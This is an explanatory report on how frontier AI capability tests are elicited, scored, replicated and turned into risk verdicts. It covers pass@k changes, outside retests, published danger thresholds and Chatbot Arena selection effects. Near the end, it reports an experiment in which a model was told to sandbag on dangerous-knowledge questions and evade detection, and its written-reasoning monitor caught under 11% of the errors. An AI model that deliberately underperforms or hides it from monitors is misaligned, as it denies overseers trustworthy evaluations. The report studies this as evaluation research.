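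Anthropic moved in the opposite direction. According to AI Lab Watch, it had planned to give its models ten attempts at AI research tasks and count a task as passed if any attempt succeeded. It expected that a model which passed 10% of the time could "likely be easily improved" to pass much more often. Later it gave models only one attempt. As the earlier pass@k example showed, such a change can lower an average score from about 65% to 10%. This affects the published figure much as rescoring the same runs would, although Anthropic changed the number of attempts.

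Anthropic's original reason is still a good one for a test meant to rule out danger, since a rare success shows that the model has the ability and that more elicitation might make it reliable. If a company changes the number of attempts, it should explain why its original reasons no longer apply. It should also recalculate earlier models' scores where it has enough runs, or readers may mistake a change in the scoring rule for a change in capability.

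### One scoring rule or several

The main argument for a single standard rule is that if every tester counted cheating as failure and gave the same number of attempts, readers could compare models from different companies and follow progress from year to year. A rule fixed in advance also prevents a developer from choosing the most convenient calculation after seeing the results. Under a shared rule, some errors would affect all models about equally, as the seven flawed tasks did with GPT-5 and Codex-Max. And a single figure makes headlines less likely to quote 270 hours without the accompanying explanation.

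A standard rule works less well when its errors differ between models. If one model cheats rarely and another cheats constantly, counting cheating as failure could rank the second lower even if it is better at solving the tasks honestly. A single rule also can't estimate both what an ordinary user gets from one attempt and what a patient attacker gets from fifty. If METR had published only the 11.3-hour estimate for Sol, it would have followed its usual practice but hidden how little the test had established.

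Testers can get most of both benefits by naming a main rule in advance and publishing the alternatives beside it, especially when an alternative would put the model on the other side of a capability threshold. They can also release the results of individual runs, as METR does along with its analysis code. Outsiders have used METR's data to try other methods, including one in the post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, and METR, in its review, tested a type of curve that an outside analyst, Gus Hamilton, had fitted first. Recalculating a score takes very little effort because nobody has to run the model again. Most of the work is in reading the transcripts to find out which successes were real, and METR needs at least one to two weeks for a full evaluation that includes this step.

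## Outside testers repeating developers' evaluations

Repeating a developer's test introduces more differences than rescoring old runs. An outside tester may use another version of the model, a different scaffold, a smaller token budget or even different questions. If the tester gets a higher score from the same model on the same tasks, and the difference isn't due to chance, the developer didn't elicit the model's full capability. A lower score shows much less, because the tester may have elicited the model less well than the developer did.

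The table gives the best-known comparisons from 2024 and 2025. A score of 1 means expert performance on RE-Bench and complete success on the cyber test.

| Test | Model | Developer's figure | Outsider's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval 2, buffer overflows | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.05 (Meta) | 1.00 (Google) |
| RE-Bench, four tasks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer version) | 0.21 (Anthropic) | 0.51 (METR) |
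| Virology Capabilities Test | o1 | 59% (OpenAI) | 35% (SecureBio) |
| Virology Capabilities Test | o3 | 59% (OpenAI) | 44% (SecureBio) |
| FrontierMath | o3 | over 25% (OpenAI) | about 10% (Epoch AI) |

### Meta's cyber tests

The Naptime scaffold made a large difference to scores on CyberSecEval 2, Meta's 2024 benchmark. In the benchmark's buffer overflow tests, a model has to exploit a memory error to make a program print a score that it could not normally reach. Meta showed the model the whole program and let it reply only with an input, without any reasoning. Meta concluded from the low scores that language models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence.

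Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought this was unrealistically difficult. Naptime let the model reason at length, browse the code, run Python, watch the program in a debugger and have its answer checked automatically. They also reran Meta's own prompt, which helps to separate the effect of the tools from the effect of repeated attempts. GPT-4 Turbo's scores were:

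| | One attempt | Ten attempts | Twenty attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With Meta's prompt, even twenty attempts produced only partial solutions, so most of the improvement came from the reasoning and tools. But Naptime barely helped the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 0.21 in twenty attempts with it and 0.19 without it. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 with Naptime, and as much as 0.72 after the researchers added a sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability.

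In a second set of tests, the model has to crash a program, and some of the gain came from better error detection. GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score with Meta's prompt doubled from 0.16 to 0.32 when software that detects memory errors more reliably was added. The score rose to 0.76 with Naptime and twenty attempts, but some of the programs had an unintended flaw that made them easy to crash. With the flaw removed, the score was 0.55.

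Meta's verdict was probably right for the models of the time. Glazunov and Brand thought such tools needed substantial progress before they could meaningfully help security researchers, who have to work out where to look in a large system. But Meta's test was poor evidence for the verdict, because a much more capable model might also have scored badly if it couldn't reason or use tools. Just over two years later, OpenAI rated one of its models Critical for cyber capabilities.

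This case also provides little evidence about how well companies test their own models, because GPT-4 Turbo is OpenAI's model and Glazunov and Brand did not retest any of Meta's.

### Four AI research tasks

Anthropic reported in its system card that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.24 on a modified subset of RE-Bench. Its predecessor, the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (often called Sonnet 3.6), scored 0.21. AI Lab Watch pointed out that METR had already got 0.51 from the predecessor on the same subset. METR's score for that model was 0.30 higher than Anthropic's, about ten times the 0.03 difference Anthropic found between the two models.

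Anthropic said that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because of differences in infrastructure, but did not explain them. Poor elicitation and the scoring rule are both possible explanations for the gap between the scores. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) describes a best-of-k scaffold, which makes several attempts and keeps the best. If METR tested Claude this way while Anthropic averaged single attempts, the scoring rule could account for much of the gap. Google's change of scoring rule for Gemini 2.5 Pro had an even larger effect.

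A score of 0.51 would probably not have changed Anthropic's verdict. The company set no danger threshold for RE-Bench, and 0.51 is well below the expert score of 1. Anthropic relied largely on 42 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified to argue that the model could not do most software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The model succeeded on those problems 23% of the time, below the threshold of 50%.

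The model came much closer to the threshold in another of Anthropic's tests, in which it had to write a program that removes near-duplicate entries from a file. It succeeded in 4 of 30 attempts, or 13%, against a threshold of 20%. Two more successes would have reached the threshold, so even a modest elicitation gap could have changed the result.

### An easier format that hid an improvement

The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well models solve problems in laboratory work. OpenAI used a format with one correct option per question, and o3 appeared to be no better than the older o1 in its results. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must select every correct option and no wrong ones. When SecureBio tested both models this way, o3 scored nine percentage points higher than o1.

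Reed and colleagues suggest that the models may have reached the ceiling of the easier format. The harder format also magnifies small improvements. Suppose a question contains five statements and a model judges each independently. A model that judges 81% of statements correctly will get all five right 35% of the time, while one that judges 85% correctly will do so 44% of the time.

OpenAI's report came out before SecureBio published its recommendation, and OpenAI used an early version of the test with slightly different questions. But Anthropic had already used the harder format for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

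OpenAI had not published its thresholds, so it is unclear whether the harder format would have changed its verdict that o3 was below the High threshold. The model had already beaten the expert baseline on this test, so that would not have been a new finding. But the harder format would have removed one reason for reassurance, the apparent lack of progress since o1.

### When the developer's figure was higher

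In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved over 25% of FrontierMath problems, while most rival models solved around 2%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reports that Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, published a score closer to 10% on 18 April 2025. According to Dataconomy (2025), OpenAI's chief research officer had said the higher score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". OpenAI had also published a lower-bound score that matched Epoch AI's result.

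The public o3 also differed from the earlier version. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes ARC Prize, which had tested the earlier version, as saying that OpenAI had tuned the public model for chat and that all its compute settings were smaller. Epoch AI added that OpenAI might have used an older set of 180 problems, while Epoch's test used 290.

The change in problems probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means o3 solved 45. If the larger set included all 180, and o3 failed all of the other 110, it would still have scored about 16%. Extra compute could explain much of the rest, since McFadyen and colleagues later found that using ten times as many tokens added about 12 points on FrontierMath, though with newer models.

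OpenAI also had an advantage over other developers. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned the benchmark's 300 core problems. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. It also reports that Epoch AI kept a separate set private.

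FrontierMath was not one of OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, so the gap did not affect a safety verdict. Epoch AI's figure was the better guide for customers because Epoch AI tested the model they could use, while OpenAI tested an earlier version with a compute budget that customers did not have.

### Government tests of Chinese models in 2026

More recent comparisons come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, which runs Chinese open-weight models on its own cloud servers. CAISI (2026) published its results for DeepSeek V4 Pro in May. In DeepSeek's own data, the model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

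Most of this disagreement seems to come from the choice of tests. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, where V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 91%. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 60%. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, while CAISI committed to its set before seeing the results. The model may also have trained on material similar to the public tests, though the scores alone can't show this.

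CAISI's figures also depend on its elicitation choices. It used a simple ReAct scaffold and a budget of 1 million tokens on PortBench and its cyber test. AISI allowed 50 million tokens on similar cyber tasks, though the two budgets are not exactly comparable because CAISI weights its tokens. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of the prompt, scaffold and token budget. It applied the same limits to every model, but the eight-month lag could be longer or shorter at a larger budget.

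The Chinese company Z.ai claimed that its GLM-5.2 fell between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. For mathematics, CAISI used Z.ai's published prompt, which asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Scores were 5–10% lower without this prompt, so an outside tester who had not found it would have underestimated the model.

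The more important difference for risk was that Z.ai had reported no cyber results. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 had cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, released only four months earlier, and that it never refused in ten tasks that involved developing exploits.

### The argument that companies under-elicit

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes AI Lab Watch, argued in 2025 that companies' reports substantially understate what their models can do. He pointed to failures that real users can fix, such as a model lacking an important tool, giving up early or putting its answer in the wrong format. He wrote that companies hide most of their elicitation and that the parts outsiders can see often look poor.

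Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet contains some support for this. In simulated network attacks, the model tended to stop after extracting only part of the data. Anthropic also tested the model on a set of biology questions without giving it search or bioinformatics tools. But the card also describes serious elicitation efforts, including testing a version of the model without safeguards, revising prompts after studying failures, and allowing up to 30 attempts at many cyber challenges.

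Stein-Perlman's main examples are the RE-Bench and Meta comparisons and Google's rescoring of Gemini. The Meta case is the clearest example of poor elicitation, but it concerns another company's model. The RE-Bench gap may partly reflect scoring, and the Gemini gap certainly does. He calls the examples "cherry-picked" and says the public information doesn't allow a systematic analysis. The examples show that a developer's figure can be far too low, but not how often this happens or how large the typical gap is.

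To build a fair sample, someone would have to choose the models and tests before seeing any results, and include the cases in which both sides agreed. CAISI's successful reproductions of developers' scores are easy to overlook because agreement attracts little attention. The two sides would also need to test the same version of a model, score it the same way and publish their token budgets. Where the results still differed, someone would have to change one condition at a time, as Glazunov and Brand did in part. The sample should also separate tests of dangerous capabilities from benchmarks that a company uses to advertise its model, since the company may try harder on those benchmarks.

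### What outsiders can repeat

Few suitable tests exist. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, and METR worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. Anyone can test an open-weight model without asking its developer, but outsiders need the company's help to test a closed model without its safeguards or with its full reasoning visible.

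METR (2026) received extensive help for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol: the final model, a "railfree" version, access to the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex scaffold. An outsider without such help may get less from a model than its developer does. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes its author's disappointing experience with o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, on difficult mathematics. The author used the ordinary chat interface and made only a few attempts per problem, and suggests that OpenAI may get more from its models by giving them more time, tools and sometimes several attempts.

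Companies that help outside testers can also restrict what those testers publish. As with gpt-oss, METR evaluated Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. The post discloses this condition, and nothing in it suggests that OpenAI suppressed a result. But if companies can withhold approval, published reports may omit some of the largest disagreements.

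## How capability results are turned into risk estimates

A test score describes how a model did on a set of tasks. To get from there to a verdict on risk, a developer has to decide who might misuse the model, how much it would add to what they can already do, how often they would try, how many of them the safeguards would stop, and how much remaining harm is acceptable. Every step depends partly on someone's judgement:

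| Step | What people can measure | What they have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The score at a stated token budget | Whether the tasks resemble the harm |
| Attacker | Token prices, records of past attacks | The attacker's skill, money, time and motives |
| Added help | How people do with and without the model | Whether this applies to other people and newer models |
| Frequency | Past attacks that someone detected | How many more people would try with AI |
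| Safeguards | The share of test attacks that get through | Whether the testers attack as well as real attackers would |
| Acceptable risk | Nothing | How much harm is too much |

An error in the score carries through all the later steps. If weak elicitation makes a model look harmless, a careful estimate of the number of attackers won't correct that error.

### What an attacker can afford

Token prices determine how far along the capability curve an attacker can afford to go. Suppose a developer charges $5 per million new tokens that a model reads, $0.50 per million tokens of earlier history that it rereads, and $25 per million tokens that it writes. Most of a long run consists of rereading, because the scaffold sends the history back to the model at every step. If an attempt uses 50 million tokens, of which 48 million are reread, 1.5 million are new and 0.5 million are written, it costs

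$24 + $7.50 + $12.50 = $44

These prices are assumed, but the total is within the range of AISI's cyber runs, which cost at most $60 with the same cap. Without the discount for rereading, the attempt would cost $260.

Ten attempts cost $440. If each has an independent 5% chance of working, the attacker has a 40% chance of at least one success. If prices then fell by 90%, $440 would buy 100 attempts, which would give the attacker a 99% chance of at least one success. A risk estimate based on ten attempts would then be out of date, even though the model would be no more capable.

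These sums are small compared with the cost of skilled labour, so the price of tokens would rarely stop a criminal group from attacking a single valuable target. Getting access to the model, building a scaffold and recognising a working attack may be bigger obstacles. Price matters more to an attacker with many targets. Ten attempts at each of 1,000 companies would cost $440,000 at the first price and $44,000 at the second.

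The rate at which the cost of a completed task is falling is harder to agree on, because it depends on what is held fixed. The cost of doing one particular task with the cheapest capable model may fall steeply from year to year, while the cost of running the newest model on the hardest tasks it can do may rise, since those tasks take longer runs and more failed attempts. GPT-6 Astra provides evidence for both trends. OpenAI reports that Astra exploited recent software flaws much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far fewer tokens. Astra's tokens cost about twice as much as an older model's, but a model that charges twice as much per token still halves the cost of a task if it needs a quarter of the tokens. However, each of Astra's failed attempts at an Erdős conjecture cost over $500.

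When a model can already do a dangerous task, the first measure is more useful because it shows how soon poorer attackers will be able to afford to do it. The second is better for estimating what the first successful attack of a new kind might cost.

### A model of cyber risk in dollars

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to put numbers on most of these steps. The team, led by researchers at SaferAI, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each kind, it calculated

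expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by 20%, the damage would rise to about $20.7 million, because 1.2^4 is about 2.07. Errors multiply in the same way, so someone who set every factor at twice its true value would overestimate the damage sixteenfold.

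The team began with a baseline in which AI gives attackers no significant help. It used records of past attacks, which are patchy because attackers publish little and victims may keep quiet to protect their reputations. It then split each attack into steps, such as getting into the network and moving between machines, and multiplied together the chances of success at each step. This assumes that the attack fails if any step fails.

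The next step was to estimate how AI would change these numbers. The team measured a model's ability by the hardest task it could solve on Cybench and on BountyBench, a set of real flaws that companies had paid people to find. For one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business, nine cybersecurity experts each estimated ten factors at five levels of model ability, making 50 estimates per expert. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts then discussed their reasoning and revised their numbers. According to the companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), this procedure is meant to reduce overconfidence, and the nuclear power industry uses expert judgement in a similar way.

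The quality of the judgements varied. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, and another gave the same estimate for every level of ability. The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers and the damage than about the chances of success, and these disagreements grew as the models became more capable. In an earlier workshop, described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), the two groups of experts settled on different lines of reasoning, so their estimates diverged. Overall, the workshop's results suggested that models of the time might raise the chance of successfully developing and deploying malware by 5–10%.

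Collecting human estimates for all nine scenarios would have taken too long, so Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts. In the ransomware scenario, which both humans and the model assessed, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. But its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's. No single factor in the formula explained most of the increase across the nine scenarios, so the choice between human and model estimates may affect the result more than any one factor does.

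The width of the experts' ranges also has a large effect. For quantities such as damage, the team used a distribution with the mean

μ = (a + 4m + b)/6

where a is the lowest value, m the most likely and b the highest. If damage is most likely to be $10 million but could be anywhere from $1 million to $100 million, the mean is $23.5 million. If a more confident expert lowers the top of the range to $20 million and changes nothing else, the mean falls to about $10 million.

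AI at the level of October 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder the attackers in those two scenarios, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the averages.

The risk model also assumes that attackers have full access to an AI system's dangerous abilities, which overstates the risk wherever safeguards work. But it measures ability by what a system can do in one attempt, which understates the risk from an attacker who can make ten attempts or pay for a larger token budget. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They published the numbers so that other experts could see where they disagree, which is difficult when a developer states its conclusion only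 in words.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Uplift, the help a model adds to what people can already do, is one of the few later steps that researchers can measure directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

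The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Four of the people with language models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of those without them (6.6%). A difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

So few people succeeded that the trial could not have reliably detected even a large effect. At the internet group's success rate, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Biologists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with language models and 12% without, so they greatly underestimated how hard the work would be. But their prediction that language models would roughly double the success rate is within the trial's margin of error.

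After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from reducing the chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it. Other results also suggested that the models helped somewhat. In the cell task, 68.8% of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with language models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

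The trial is weaker evidence about the systems of 2026, partly because of the models it used. Most of the work took place with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 arrived only in August. These models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and later models may make these mistakes less often. But better test scores can't show whether novices would now succeed. o3 had already scored 44% on SecureBio's virology test, about twice the experts' average of 22%, yet access to models of that generation produced no clear increase in completions.

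The participants also differed from a determined attacker. Most were undergraduates, who had four hours of training in using language models and could not study the subject between sessions. In the group with language models, 40% never uploaded an image for a model to examine. The heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, less than 3% of the cap on a single attempt in AISI's cyber tests. This was closer to ordinary use than to strong elicitation. But more use might not have helped, since people who used more tokens per session did no better at growing cells.

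Two features of the study by Hong and colleagues made success easier than it would be for an attacker. The laboratory supplied equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain, and participants did the tasks separately instead of running a whole project. The eight-week limit made success harder, since an attacker might be willing to spend a year. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, or of what people could do with extra tools and scaffolds. The result is good evidence that novices with mid-2025 chatbots and two months to work would usually fail, but weak evidence about experts or people using agents that plan the work for them.

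### How much safeguards prevent

Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous conversations), and Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers could get around all safeguards. A developer that relies on safeguards therefore needs a separate estimate of how many attacks they stop. OpenAI tested its models on prompts designed to get past their refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of requests for prohibited help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

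Like capability scores, these figures depend on the number of attempts. If each prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and outside the test an attacker also faces classifiers and the risk of losing the account. Another test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) accounts for repeated attempts by passing the model only if it withstands every attack within a given budget.

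Weak testing can both lower a model's capability score, through poor elicitation, and make its safeguards look stronger than they are, through unskilled attacks. Both errors lower the risk estimate, so a developer can't count on one to cancel the other.

### Unexplained verdicts in 2025

Reed and colleagues found that the 2025 reports didn't specify which results would have changed their conclusions, and AI Lab Watch made the same complaint about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI, for example, concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but did not explain why it placed o3 below the threshold despite the model's strong biology scores.

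The complaint also applied to cyber tests. OpenAI said its models solved too few professional-level capture-the-flag challenges to be dangerous, but one of its systems had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI didn't say what percentage would be dangerous. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on all three of its simulated networks, but didn't give the results. Sonnet 3.7 had passed two of the three, so Opus 4 must have done well, yet Anthropic still judged that the model lacked dangerous capabilities.

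These verdicts may all have been correct, but readers couldn't tell how much difference better elicitation would have made. If a developer would change its verdict at 75%, a score of 70% is a serious warning, because a slightly better scaffold could close the gap. If the threshold is 99%, the same score leaves more room for error.

### Published thresholds for biology in 2026

OpenAI's system card for Astra answers part of this complaint. It gives a numerical "indicative threshold" for each biology test. For the High level, which concerns help for novices with known threats, the company used four tests of practical laboratory knowledge:

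| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, and as a precaution OpenAI decided to treat it as High. One of the three was for questions about tacit knowledge (practical know-how that people rarely write down). Astra refused many of these questions, and its score is above the threshold only if every refusal counts as a correct answer, which is how OpenAI scores refusals to get a conservative upper bound.

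Readers can now see how close each result was to its threshold, but not how OpenAI combines the four. OpenAI doesn't say whether two results above the thresholds would have been enough to change its verdict. It says laboratory studies of uplift might eventually do so, but not what they would have to find. A trial like that of Hong and colleagues would be relevant, though a result as uncertain as theirs could support either side.

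For the Critical level, which includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, Astra fell short of the threshold on all four tests. It came closest on a test of predicting which variants of a virus's shell would assemble properly, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI says setting thresholds for the other three was difficult. It used internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, so those thresholds rest on expert judgement, although the scores are measured. Publishing the thresholds at least lets outsiders see and challenge that judgement.

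### The Critical verdict for cyber

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber has no comparable number. A model meets it if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A model also meets it if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out this level for Astra, it gave no scores, but it paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet its stricter security rules. The September announcement that Astra had reached the level included much more evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, though OpenAI thought Astra's familiarity with old flaws might have inflated the result. On one task, Astra failed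 to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one from 2024 and used that.

OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August 2026. During the test, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

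This is strong evidence because the model has demonstrated success on tasks close to the harm that the threshold describes, and better elicitation could only have strengthened the case. Generalising from one browser and one operating system to "many" critical systems still requires judgement. The September announcement doesn't specify what result would have led OpenAI to decide that Astra was below the threshold, so the 2025 complaint still applies to cyber.

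Conclusions that a model lacks a capability are less reliable. OpenAI concluded that Astra was below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement, and both conclusions depend on the tests having drawn out what the model could do. In another experiment, the company told Astra to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra sandbagging covertly. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment isn't evidence that it sandbagged in the tests behind OpenAI's conclusions. But it means that the absence of suspicious reasoning in those tests offers little reassurance that it didn't.

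### Anthropic's test of faster research

Anthropic's judgments about AI research depend less on benchmark scores. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic concluded that the model was "not close to substituting for" the company's research scientists and engineers, and that it did not cross the threshold for a dramatic acceleration of research attributable to AI. The September card for Claude Opus 5.5 defines the acceleration test more specifically, as a sustained twofold speed-up.

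The criteria for changing this test's verdict are set in advance. The test also avoids some of the problems of elicitation, because Anthropic's own researchers have a strong incentive to get as much as they can from the model in their daily work. However, the test detects an acceleration only after it has begun, when the company may have less time to respond.

It is difficult to decide how much of any speed-up is due to AI. Suppose a company's research output doubles in a year in which it also adds enough staff and computers to raise output by 50%. AI would account for a speed-up of about 1.33 (2 divided by 1.5), well below the threshold. If the staff and computers had raised output by only 10%, AI would account for a speed-up of about 1.8. Nobody can observe what the company would have achieved without AI, so someone has to estimate it, and whether the speed-up is judged to meet the threshold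 may depend on that estimate.

Anthropic also has its own models rate how much of its AI research has been automated, and publishes the results as an index. Even an accurate index would not directly measure how much AI speeds up research. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.33 times as fast. A twofold speed-up would require AI to do half the work instantly, or to make people faster at the rest. The ratings could also be too high or too low, since a model may misjudge how much of a project depended on a person's ideas. People would have to rate a sample of the same projects independently to show how large that error is.

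## What developers gain from high or low figures, and the evidence of an effect

Developers choose most of the settings that affect a capability estimate, and they have a stake in the result. A high score on the benchmarks they advertise helps them sell the model and attract investors, but a low score on tests of dangerous capabilities usually costs them less. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a High or Critical rating requires safeguards that can add costs and delay a product. Evidence of danger may also lead governments to regulate.

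But a developer can gain from a high danger score too. Customers and governments can take it as evidence that the model is powerful, and a company arguing for stricter rules, which might burden its competitors more, can cite it in support. So knowing that a company has an interest in a danger score isn't enough to predict which way the score will be biased.

The same skill can matter in both advertising and safety reports. Companies advertise their models' coding scores, and Anthropic also used hard coding problems from SWE-bench Verified to argue that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below a danger threshold. A company could make a model look capable in its advertising and harmless in its safety report by allowing more attempts or a larger token budget on the advertised tests than on the safety tests. Readers could detect this if the company published the settings for both.

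### Low scores without a motive

Thorough elicitation is slow and expensive, so haste alone can produce low scores. METR, for example, had little time to evaluate GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It received an early version on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. OpenAI confirmed on 11 November that the second version was final, but warned METR the next day that a bug might have affected that version and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR collected most of its published results after this warning and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

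Developers also hurry. When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, the system card described tests of a substantially weaker version, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*. He quotes an OpenAI employee who explained that progress was so rapid that the company had to write more of these cards. The employee added that the danger tests were meant to certify that models were not dangerous, and were not strict capability evaluations "for showcasing". This was one person's informal remark, but it suggests that a company may put less effort into danger tests because it doesn't intend them to show off what a model can do.

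Testers can also introduce a bias, without meaning to mislead anyone, by checking disappointing results more carefully than reassuring ones. Suppose a software fault lowers the score in 20% of tests. If testers find and fix 90% of these faults in tests of advertised capabilities, where a low score is disappointing, but only 30% in tests of dangerous capabilities, where a low score is reassuring, the fault will remain in 2% of the advertised-capability results and 14% of the dangerous-capability results.

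### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The most detailed evidence on flattering scores comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena. Visitors enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard uses these votes to score each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. The score measures what voters prefer, which may differ from how well a model can do a difficult task.

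In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some companies tested many versions of a model privately and could then publish only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 private versions in one month before releasing Llama 4, plus 16 on the leaderboard for models that process images. Google tested ten over three months. The researchers found no private models from academic laboratories in that period.

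Choosing the highest of several noisy scores exaggerates how good the chosen model is. Suppose a company submits 27 identical copies of a model, and random variation in the votes gives each score a 95% margin of error of 20 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. If the versions differ, choosing the best also brings a real improvement, at least in what voters prefer. When a company publishes only the winning score, readers cannot tell how much of it comes from real improvement and how much from chance.

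Singh and colleagues also tried this on the live leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. LMArena points out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. That is correct, but a company can exploit this noise by publishing only the higher score. LMArena also says that any provider may test as many versions as it likes, capacity permitting, and that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024.

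The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues say one of their simulations shows a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, but elsewhere in the paper they give about 50 points for 20 versions. LMArena objects that they chose the amount of variation in the simulation arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. LMArena's estimate is more plausible for versions that differ little, because the noise left after 3,000 votes is smaller than the margins in the live experiment.

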